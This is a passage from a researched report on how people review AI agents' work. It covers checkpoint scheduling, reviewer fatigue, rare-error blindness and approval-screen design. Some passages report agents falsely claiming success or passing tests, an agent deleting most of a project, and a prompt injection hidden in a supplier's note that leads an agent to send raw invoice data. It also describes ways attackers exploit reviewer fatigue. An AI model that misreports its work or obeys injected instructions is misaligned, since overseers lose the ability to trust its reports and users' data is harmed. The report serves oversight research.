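where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The first term, c, is the time the user takes to confirm the result at the checkpoint. S(i, j) is the probability that all the steps since the last check were right, which is the product of their success rates. In that case, V(j) is the expected time for the remaining steps if the user always chooses the best next checkpoint.

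F(i, m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. The user then spends time g on each of the m − i steps she must inspect, k on explaining the correction, and e on each of the j − m + 1 steps the agent must redo. She is then sure of the work only up to step m − 1, so V(m − 1) remains.

The best schedule is calculated backwards from the last step, because V(N) is zero once the user has verified that step. In the paper's example, a task has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time k because every error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it.

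If the user has verified step 4, the only possible checkpoint is after step 5. She spends one unit confirming, and with probability 0.15 she has to inspect the step, have it redone and face the same situation again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives about 1.5. If she has only verified up to step 3, checking after step 4 would take 3.1 units in all and waiting until after step 5 would take 2.4, so she should wait. Making the same comparison at each earlier point gives the full solution.

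| Last verified step | Best next checkpoint | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and again at the end. She checks after step 3 only if an error at step 2 has sent her back to step 1. (The paper's chart matches this schedule if its "start" means the next step to run.) The expected time is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check is worth the time it takes because the first two steps are the least reliable, and an error there would spoil every later step.

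The number of checkpoints depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it placed just one, at the end. Checkpoints were also farther apart when confirmation took longer or when diagnosis or redoing was faster.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, with the error in the same place both times. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Almost all of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time with the checkpoints.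 Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more.

These savings are probably larger than most offices would see. The comparison used runs that contained an error, and in a run without one, extra checkpoints only take up time. The participants also had to wait while the agent worked, and this waiting made up 78% of the average task time. A clerk who enters other invoices in the meantime loses much less time when the agent repeats its steps. She may not even need the agent to repeat them, since in two of the earlier trials with documents, participants downloaded the file and fixed the mistake themselves. These points favour fewer checkpoints on short, reliable tasks.

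The model also accounts only for time, so if the agent were reliable enough, it could schedule no check before an irreversible payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. For now, an organisation can first set stops at commit steps, then use the model only for the steps between them.

### When a checkpoint misses the error

The model assumes that a user who checks the work always sees whether it is right, but in 5 of the 40 trials in the paper's preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, from the cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

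The most frequent agent error in that study was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and the screenshot. For example, the list gave 4 July as the start date, but the screen showed 9 July. A user who read only the list would have missed the error and approved the agent's work.

The five-step example can show the effect of a lower catch rate. Suppose that each checkpoint reveals an error with probability d, however many steps it covers, and that nobody rechecks steps the user has approved. A step with success rate s then ends up right with probability s / (1 − (1 − s)d), and the product of these probabilities over the five steps is the share of runs that finish without an error.

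| Catch rate (illustrative) | Runs that finish without an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 88% |
| 1 | 100% |

By this formula, checking after every step, after steps 2 and 5, or only at the end leaves the same share of bad runs, because each error gets exactly one chance of being caught. Under these assumptions, extra checkpoints can save time but can't make the finished work more accurate.

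More frequent stops can reduce missed errors if they raise the catch rate. A reviewer may notice more when she has only two steps to check. In the 48-person test, each confirmation took 38% less time with the model's checkpoints, but this doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors. A final check of the whole result could also catch errors missed earlier. With two independent checks, a catch rate of 0.7 would rise to 0.91. But a clerk who has already approved the wrong supplier probably won't judge the name independently the second time, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

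Extra checks can also lower the catch rate. If a company switched from one careful check at the end, with a catch rate of 0.9, to five hurried ones at 0.7, the share of runs with an undetected error would rise from 12% to 31%.

A missed error is also harder to find later, because in the model the user starts diagnosing from the last step she approved. If she wrongly approved step 2, she will look for the cause among steps 3 to 5 and may have the agent redo steps that didn't cause the problem.

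### How many requests a reviewer can handle

Turan's June 2026 paper explores what happens if the catch rate falls as the requests pile up. It describes a model and contains no study of people. The model reviewer catches everything for the first C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches a floor of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

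where ℓ is the number of requests so far. Turan applied this to 125 actions by programming agents, such as deleting files or releasing software, which an AI model had scored for risk. The simulated guard sent every action above a certain score to the reviewer and let the rest run. A dangerous action could then get through in two ways, because the guard had let it run or because the tired reviewer had approved it.

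| Requests before reliability falls (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that attention declines, and the paper doesn't fit the shape of the decline to real reviewers. The percentages don't apply to an office, because Turan chose hard cases and was the only person to label them, and two-thirds of those cases called for approval or blocking, far more than in a normal week of invoices. The model also doesn't include breaks in which the reviewer recovers.

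An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% reached that rate only after about 100. A fraudster could similarly send a company many harmless invoices before a forged one.

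How quickly real reviewers lose attention has to be measured, but simple arithmetic already gives a reason to count prompts before switching an agent on. With 400 invoices a month, a clerk handles about 20 each working day. At three prompts per invoice, she answers 60 a day. If she starts fresh each morning with a capacity of 25 prompts, an illustrative figure, her reliability under the model would be 30% by the last one. At one prompt per invoice, just before submission, she would stay within her capacity all day. If an agent needs a check at nearly every step, the company should give it a shorter task, since more prompts may only use up the attention needed for the important ones.

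## Why people approve without looking

Turan's model assumes that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that real people do. The article explains why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, would stop asking most users to approve each action.

### One dangerous request in a long series

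A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered an AI agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in a blog post that the other 11% would still have run.

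With this many testers, chance can't explain such a low figure (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%), but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and it doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how often testers refused harmless ones. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so some may have seen little reason to read closely. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

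The work was also programming, and a clerk comparing €1,840 on a form with €1,840 on an invoice has an easier job than a tester reading a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the clerk's catch rate. Still, a company could lose a lot by wrongly assuming that its reviewers catch most errors. In the earlier invoice example, with a 70% catch rate, the agent was worth using unless a missed error caused more than 972 minutes of work. At 13.6%, that threshold falls to 81 minutes.

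### What an approval rate can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve.

The share of proposals that reviewers refuse is

p·d + (1 − p)·f

where p and d are the error rate and catch rate from the cost rule, and f is the share of sound proposals that reviewers refuse anyway. Very different reviewers can produce the same 97% (illustrative figures):

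| Proposals that are wrong | Catch rate | Sound proposals refused | Proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
| 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

An approval rate doesn't show how carefully people review, because a reviewer who catches every error and one who catches none can have the same rate. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If the rate has risen since, users may be reading less, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad commands.

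Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So users are willing to refuse the agent, at least when they can see what it intends to do. But a plan contains choices about how to do the work, and a user can reject a sound one because she prefers another approach. The 39% doesn't show how many commands people would refuse if they read them all.

### Checking that doesn't find the error

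Some reviewers check the work and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent error, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

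Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors that had recorded results. In the other 43 cases they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was almost as high when they missed an error (4.12) as when they fixed one (4.30).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but it was often the wrong check. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they tested something relevant to the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the error. Participants recognised the error in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors in other ways.

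In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. A clerk can make a similar mistake by carefully checking an invoice's total but not its currency.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught the error than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the error and 3.49 when they missed it. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 on those where they missed it,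 though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

The 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, because the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Some participants said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

### Blanket approval and uninformative prompts

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had destroyed or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. (A report could count under both.)

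A request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more slowly wouldn't help, because it doesn't show that code. An accounts agent that asks "Submit this entry?" without showing the amount creates the same problem.

Blanket approval can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. One user switched off an agent's delete protection to let it clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Switching off prompts is common. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

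The reports come mostly from people who had a problem and posted about it, so they can't show how often approval fails or how often it prevents harm. The reviewer was rarely the only cause. Zhong and colleagues also blamed the AI model in 168 reports and the software around it in 218.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees again and again. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a paper quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), measured it with brain scans and eye tracking. Within a session, people looked at repeated warnings fewer times, and activity fell in the parts of the brain that process vision. Attention partly recovered overnight when the warnings stopped, but still declined over the working week.

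The last section's example of a clerk whose capacity for 25 prompts resets each morning is therefore probably too optimistic. By Friday she may pay less attention to her first prompt than she did on Monday. The study also found that warnings held attention better when their appearance changed, which matters for the design of the review screen.

Unlike tiredness, habituation is specific to whatever is repeated. A clerk who has stopped reading the approval box may still read an unfamiliar letter with care. Habituation could explain part of the decline in Anthropic's experiment, though boredom could too. Approval prompts differ from the warnings in the 2018 study because the supplier and amount change each time. But the box and the Allow button stay the same, and someone who has stopped reading won't see that the amount is new.

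In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher.

### Why rare errors get missed

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. In a simulated baggage check, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on cancer screening. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

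*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People needed much more evidence before they reported a target (standardised difference 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from other objects showed no reliable change.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each entry gives a reviewer some level of suspicion, which averages 0 for sound entries and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She refuses an entry if her suspicion exceeds a threshold t. To make as few wrong decisions as possible, she should set it at

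t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is again the share of entries that are wrong. If half of them are wrong, the best threshold is 1, and she misses 16% of the errors. If only 4% are wrong, it rises to about 2.6, and she misses 72%. She is just as good at telling right from wrong as before. The higher threshold even reduces her wrong decisions from 16% of entries to about 3%, because she queries far fewer sound ones.

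But this calculation gives missed errors and needless queries equal weight. If a missed error is 24 times as bad, the best threshold at 4% returns to 1. In the invoice example, a missed error takes 30 minutes to resolve and a needless query perhaps one minute. The clerk should therefore be about as suspicious as if half the entries were wrong, which is hard to keep up when 24 out of 25 are correct.

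Reviewers may be most likely to miss the rarest kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who reliably spots wrong dates could miss a forged bank account number, because she may see one only once in several years.

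Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. In some tasks, people may also get into the habit of pressing the same key and answer before they have finished looking. That habit could easily form in an office where the right answer is nearly always Allow.

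The effect may be weaker in offices than in laboratories. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, but clerks seldom get this feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so weaker results may have gone unpublished. Finally, an office task such as comparing two amounts is more clear-cut than looking for a knife in an X-ray image.

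If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 4% to 1% and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 40% (illustrative figures). Undetected errors still halve, from 1.2% of entries to 0.6%. But the review now catches an error in 0.4% of entries, down from 2.8%, while the clerk still spends a minute on each entry.

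### Loss of skill and situation awareness

Habituation can set in within minutes. Over months or years, reviewers can also lose the ability to judge the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

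A clerk who has typed in invoices for years knows that the furniture supplier bills in euros and never charges for delivery. She has no rule for this, but a delivery charge would look odd to her. If she only checks the agent's entries from now on, that knowledge will slowly go out of date. A colleague who joins next year may never learn it, and could approve a delivery charge even after reading every line.

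Reviewers can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is currently happening in the work. Someone who receives a prompt at step 30 hasn't followed the first 29 steps, and the screen may not show that the agent opened the wrong supplier's record at step 2. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would do what its plan said or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

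The evidence for lasting skill loss among people who review agents' work is weaker than the evidence for habituation or the low-prevalence effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without an experiment, and it draws on evidence from other kinds of automation, from essay writing with chatbots and from developers' accounts of their work. The results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that skill helps reviewers find errors. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others, which is some evidence against rapid skill loss. But the study covered only a single session with 36 people, so it can't show the effects of years of reviewing.

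### When reviewers do push back

People say they check some requests more closely than others. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, but 76.6% said they looked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the entire C drive, said they would ask the agent for its reasons and preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

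These answers seem inconsistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and some probably overestimated their care. A person can also sincerely intend to check every deletion but fail to notice that a prompt is for a deletion.

People did much better in Yan's simulated day, blocking about 60% of the overreach when they had to decide on every action. They had little time to get used to the prompts, the requests concerned everyday matters, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. The frequency of overreach alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because participants did no better when an AI model had already approved most of the harmless actions.

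A recent failure may make reviewers more alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The result is only suggestive, because the second figure comes from just six people and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

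Participants improved more after learning, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised an error when they saw the evidence. Practice may account for some of this improvement. Office reviewers also get practice, but they usually don't see their results, because nobody tells them which errors they approved.

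## What the reviewer should see and do

A reviewer can judge only what the screen shows. If it shows only a request for approval or the agent's own description of its work, even a careful reviewer may approve a wrong entry.

### Why the agent's account isn't evidence

When an agent finishes a task, the person who assigned it often reads only the agent's final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work these reports cover. They analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. In the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and an action log, they matched each claim in the report to the logged actions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

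Some omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and reviewers don't want to read about every click. The median report made only four claims. But reports were hardly more complete when the developer kept the agent's code than when the developer later changed it, so an incomplete report is not a sign that the code will need changes.

Some of the claims were also wrong. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to describe the plan instead of the work. An invoice agent that planned to compare the total with the purchase order but skipped that step might likewise report having done it.

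Those sessions all involved programming, but computer-use agents are no better at reporting their failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The agent failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those runs (90%) it claimed success at the end. In 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" before declaring the task done.

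A reviewer could have predicted whether the agent completed a task about as well from its usual success rate as from its claim of success. The agent completed 80.3% of all tasks, and 80.7% of the tasks on which it claimed success.

The 90% figure comes from a single system, though *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found a similar rate, with false reports of completion in 111 of 125 failed tasks (89%). Other agents fail more visibly. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) covers 3,469 failed runs by nine agents, and in 1,887 of them (54%) the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Agents that worked only from the screen often never declared a run finished. In another 336 runs, the agent made every required change but also broke a condition it should have left alone. A reviewer who checked only the fields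 she expected to change would have approved those runs.

An agent's report can be wrong in only a small detail. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, counts 679 cases in which an agent misstated what it had done. One user later discovered that the agent had missed one of the 15 files to be updated, despite reporting otherwise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant read in the agent's running text that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

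Asking the agent whether an action is acceptable doesn't solve the problem either. In *SEAM* (2026), one model answered "stop" in 277 harmful tasks when asked about the screen, but confirmed the harmful item in 189 of those tasks when acting as an agent.

The reviewer's evidence must therefore come from the software that carried out the actions and from the system the agent changed. A program can also check the log for signs of trouble, such as long runs and repeated actions. A monitor built by Kumar and colleagues detected 42% of failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. But it caught none of the failures in document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly but incorrectly. So a review screen for invoices shouldn't present the absence of an alarm as a sign that the work is correct.

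### Four screens for the same request

A full log contains better evidence than a self-report, but the reviewer still has to find the few entries that matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

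The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen had a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of every event in time order. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect above the buttons, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

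| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds (0.1 to 11.0).

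People also refused more sound requests as the screens became fuller, so greater suspicion may be part of the explanation. But people with the fourth screen were also better at telling sound requests from wrong ones than people with the short description. In the simple model of suspicion used earlier for rare errors, sound and wrong items were 2 standard deviations apart. The same calculation puts them about 1.3 apart for the short description and 1.8 for the fourth screen.

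Whether this is worth the extra time depends on how long a missed error takes to resolve. Suppose a company reviews 400 invoices a month, 4% of them wrong, and replaces the short description with the fourth screen. (These figures are illustrative, apart from the rates and times in the table.) Its reviewers would catch about five more errors, which saves 148 minutes if each missed error takes 30 minutes to resolve. They would also spend 113 more minutes deciding, about 22 on needless queries at a minute each, and 10 on fixing the errors they caught. The time saved would roughly equal the time added. The fourth screen saves time overall when missed errors take longer than that to resolve, although with so few wrong invoices reviewers would probably catch a smaller share than the volunteers did.

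### What the fourth screen does differently

Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles. The screen repeats the user's instruction word for word, because a reviewer working from memory may forget the restriction. It also shows the exact action that will run, taken from the software's record rather than the agent's paraphrase. If anything changes after approval, the software checks again.

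The statement above the buttons combines the pending action with the earlier steps needed to understand it. It describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. She can open the events behind each claim, and if the software lacks evidence for something, the screen has to show that the evidence is missing.

The last principle matters because the statement can be wrong, although participants in the experiment saw only correct statements. When the researchers tested the monitoring software separately on 120 forbidden actions, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. If the software misses a consequence, the screen doesn't show it, and a reviewer who has come to rely on the statement may not look further. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong statements.

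The software also needs the user's own restriction to compare against. Without it, the monitor detected 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and raised three times as many false alarms. A generic warning such as "This action shares data" is therefore a weak substitute. Even the full design has limits. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the fourth screen, the same number as with the log.

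### When a clearer display only adds confidence

Three studies at Microsoft Research suggest more caution about clearer displays. In each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company check the work of a computer-use agent. The first study used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

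The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with cited sources, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. The flowchart drew the most attention to the agent's process, which can seem reasonable even when the agent has misread a number. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

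The third study combined the checklist with links to the log and highlighted screenshots. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published breakdown implies that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With 12 people the estimates are imprecise, but they give no evidence that the new display helped participants catch more errors.

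These results may look worse than those of the four-screen experiment because the summary came from a different source. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand, following the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. In the four-screen experiment, the statement came from recorded events and left the verdict to the reviewer. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also used different tasks and had few participants. It is still a good reason not to put green ticks on a review screen when only the agent has checked the item.

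The list of assumptions seems more useful. Several participants praised it, and some used it to find errors. An estimated ticket price stands out under a heading for the agent's assumptions, but not in a list of completed steps.

Where the evidence appears on the screen also matters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people supervising an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. One panel showed the agent's plan as text and another showed its live actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

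In 14 of the 16 tasks, people supervising the agent were still less likely to fall for the manipulation than when they worked alone, mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they reported noticing fewer of the manipulations. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked, not the alternatives. Tang and colleagues recommend putting highlights and explanations directly on the page. For an invoice, this means showing each entry next to the line of the PDF that supports it, so that the clerk doesn't have to remember the number while switching windows.

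### Making the reviewer answer

A clerk can press Allow without reading the evidence, even when the screen shows everything she needs. Some designs therefore ask her for something she can give only after looking at the source. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions.

The reviewer can answer before she sees the agent's answer. For example, a clerk looks at the PDF and chooses which department should pay before the screen shows the agent's choice. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It suits judgements where any suggestion from the agent would sound plausible.

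When the critical value is a number, such as a total, the reviewer can read it from the PDF and type it in herself. The software then compares her entry with the amount in the form, which has to stay hidden until she has done so, or she may just copy it. A mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong, so she should look at the PDF again before changing anything.

She can also click on the part of the document that supports an entry. This would expose a value the agent had estimated, like the youth ticket price, because no line in the document supports it. It also helps when an invoice contains several similar figures and the agent may have mistaken the subtotal for the total.

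A box marked "I have checked this entry" does none of this, because anyone can tick it without looking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their programming experiment. Interviewees described keeping busy with an agent by approving commands and replying "yes" or "no" without thinking about the content.

The evidence for forcing steps comes mainly from research on people making decisions with AI advice, which is a different job from approving an agent's actions all day. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in 2021 that these steps can reduce overreliance on AI. None of the four screens in the approval experiment included such a step, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave the idea to future work. An office that adds one should therefore measure how much it raises the catch rate and how long it takes.

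The cost rule shows how large the gain would have to be. An extra step that takes t minutes per item is worth its time if

t < p·Δd·(L − f)

where Δd is the increase in the catch rate, and p, L and f mean the same as in that rule. With the earlier illustrative figures (4% of invoices wrong, a 30-minute loss and a two-minute fix), typing the total in five seconds pays off if it raises the catch rate by at least 7.4 percentage points. That seems achievable. Retyping six fields in 45 seconds would have to raise it by 67 points, which is impossible if reviewers already catch 70%. For a change of bank details with a loss equivalent to 10,000 minutes, however, even three minutes of independent entry would pay off with a gain of less than one point.

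A forcing step is therefore usually best used on the one or two fields where a mistake would do the most harm. But a clerk who always types the amount may stop reading the currency. The software could ask for the amount every time and add one other field at random, such as the currency or the due date. This variation may also slow habituation, as it did with security warnings.

### Grouping items and correcting them

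Reviewers often see requests in the order the agent produces them, which may be a poor order for checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so the reviewer can evaluate related actions side by side. They don't measure the effect, but the benefit is easy to see for some errors. If an agent reads 04/05 as 5 April instead of 4 May on every invoice from a British supplier, each date looks plausible by itself. In a table of that supplier's invoices, the clerk might notice that an invoice numbered between the March and May ones is due before its goods arrived.

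Grouping makes sense for reading, but it is risky if one button approves the whole group. A clerk who looks closely at the first five rows of a table and then presses "Approve all" has approved the other 15 without looking at them. The one file in 15 that the agent never updated could be missed this way. The screen can let her mark each row, and the software can take unusual rows out of the table, such as those with a new supplier or an amount far above the normal range. Changes to bank details should always appear on a separate screen.

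Reviewers also need options besides approving and refusing. In the first Microsoft study, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. If a clerk can only approve or refuse, an entry with one wrong field has to go back to the agent, which may repeat the whole task and make a new mistake. She may also be tempted to let a small error pass to avoid the trouble. Correcting the field herself takes a few seconds, and the software can record the old and new values.

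A fourth button, "Can't tell", can cover cases she can't settle, such as an unreadable scan or an invoice that doesn't name the department. It sends the entry to a colleague with a note of what is missing. Without that button she has to guess, and the log will record her guess as an approval. After any correction, the software has to treat the entry as a new one, because an approval of €1,480 shouldn't also cover €1,840.

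### One invoice on two screens

Suppose that the agent has filled in the form for the furniture supplier's €1,840 invoice. It has entered €1,480 and charged the purchase to the sales department, though the invoice doesn't name a department. (The details of both screens are illustrative.)

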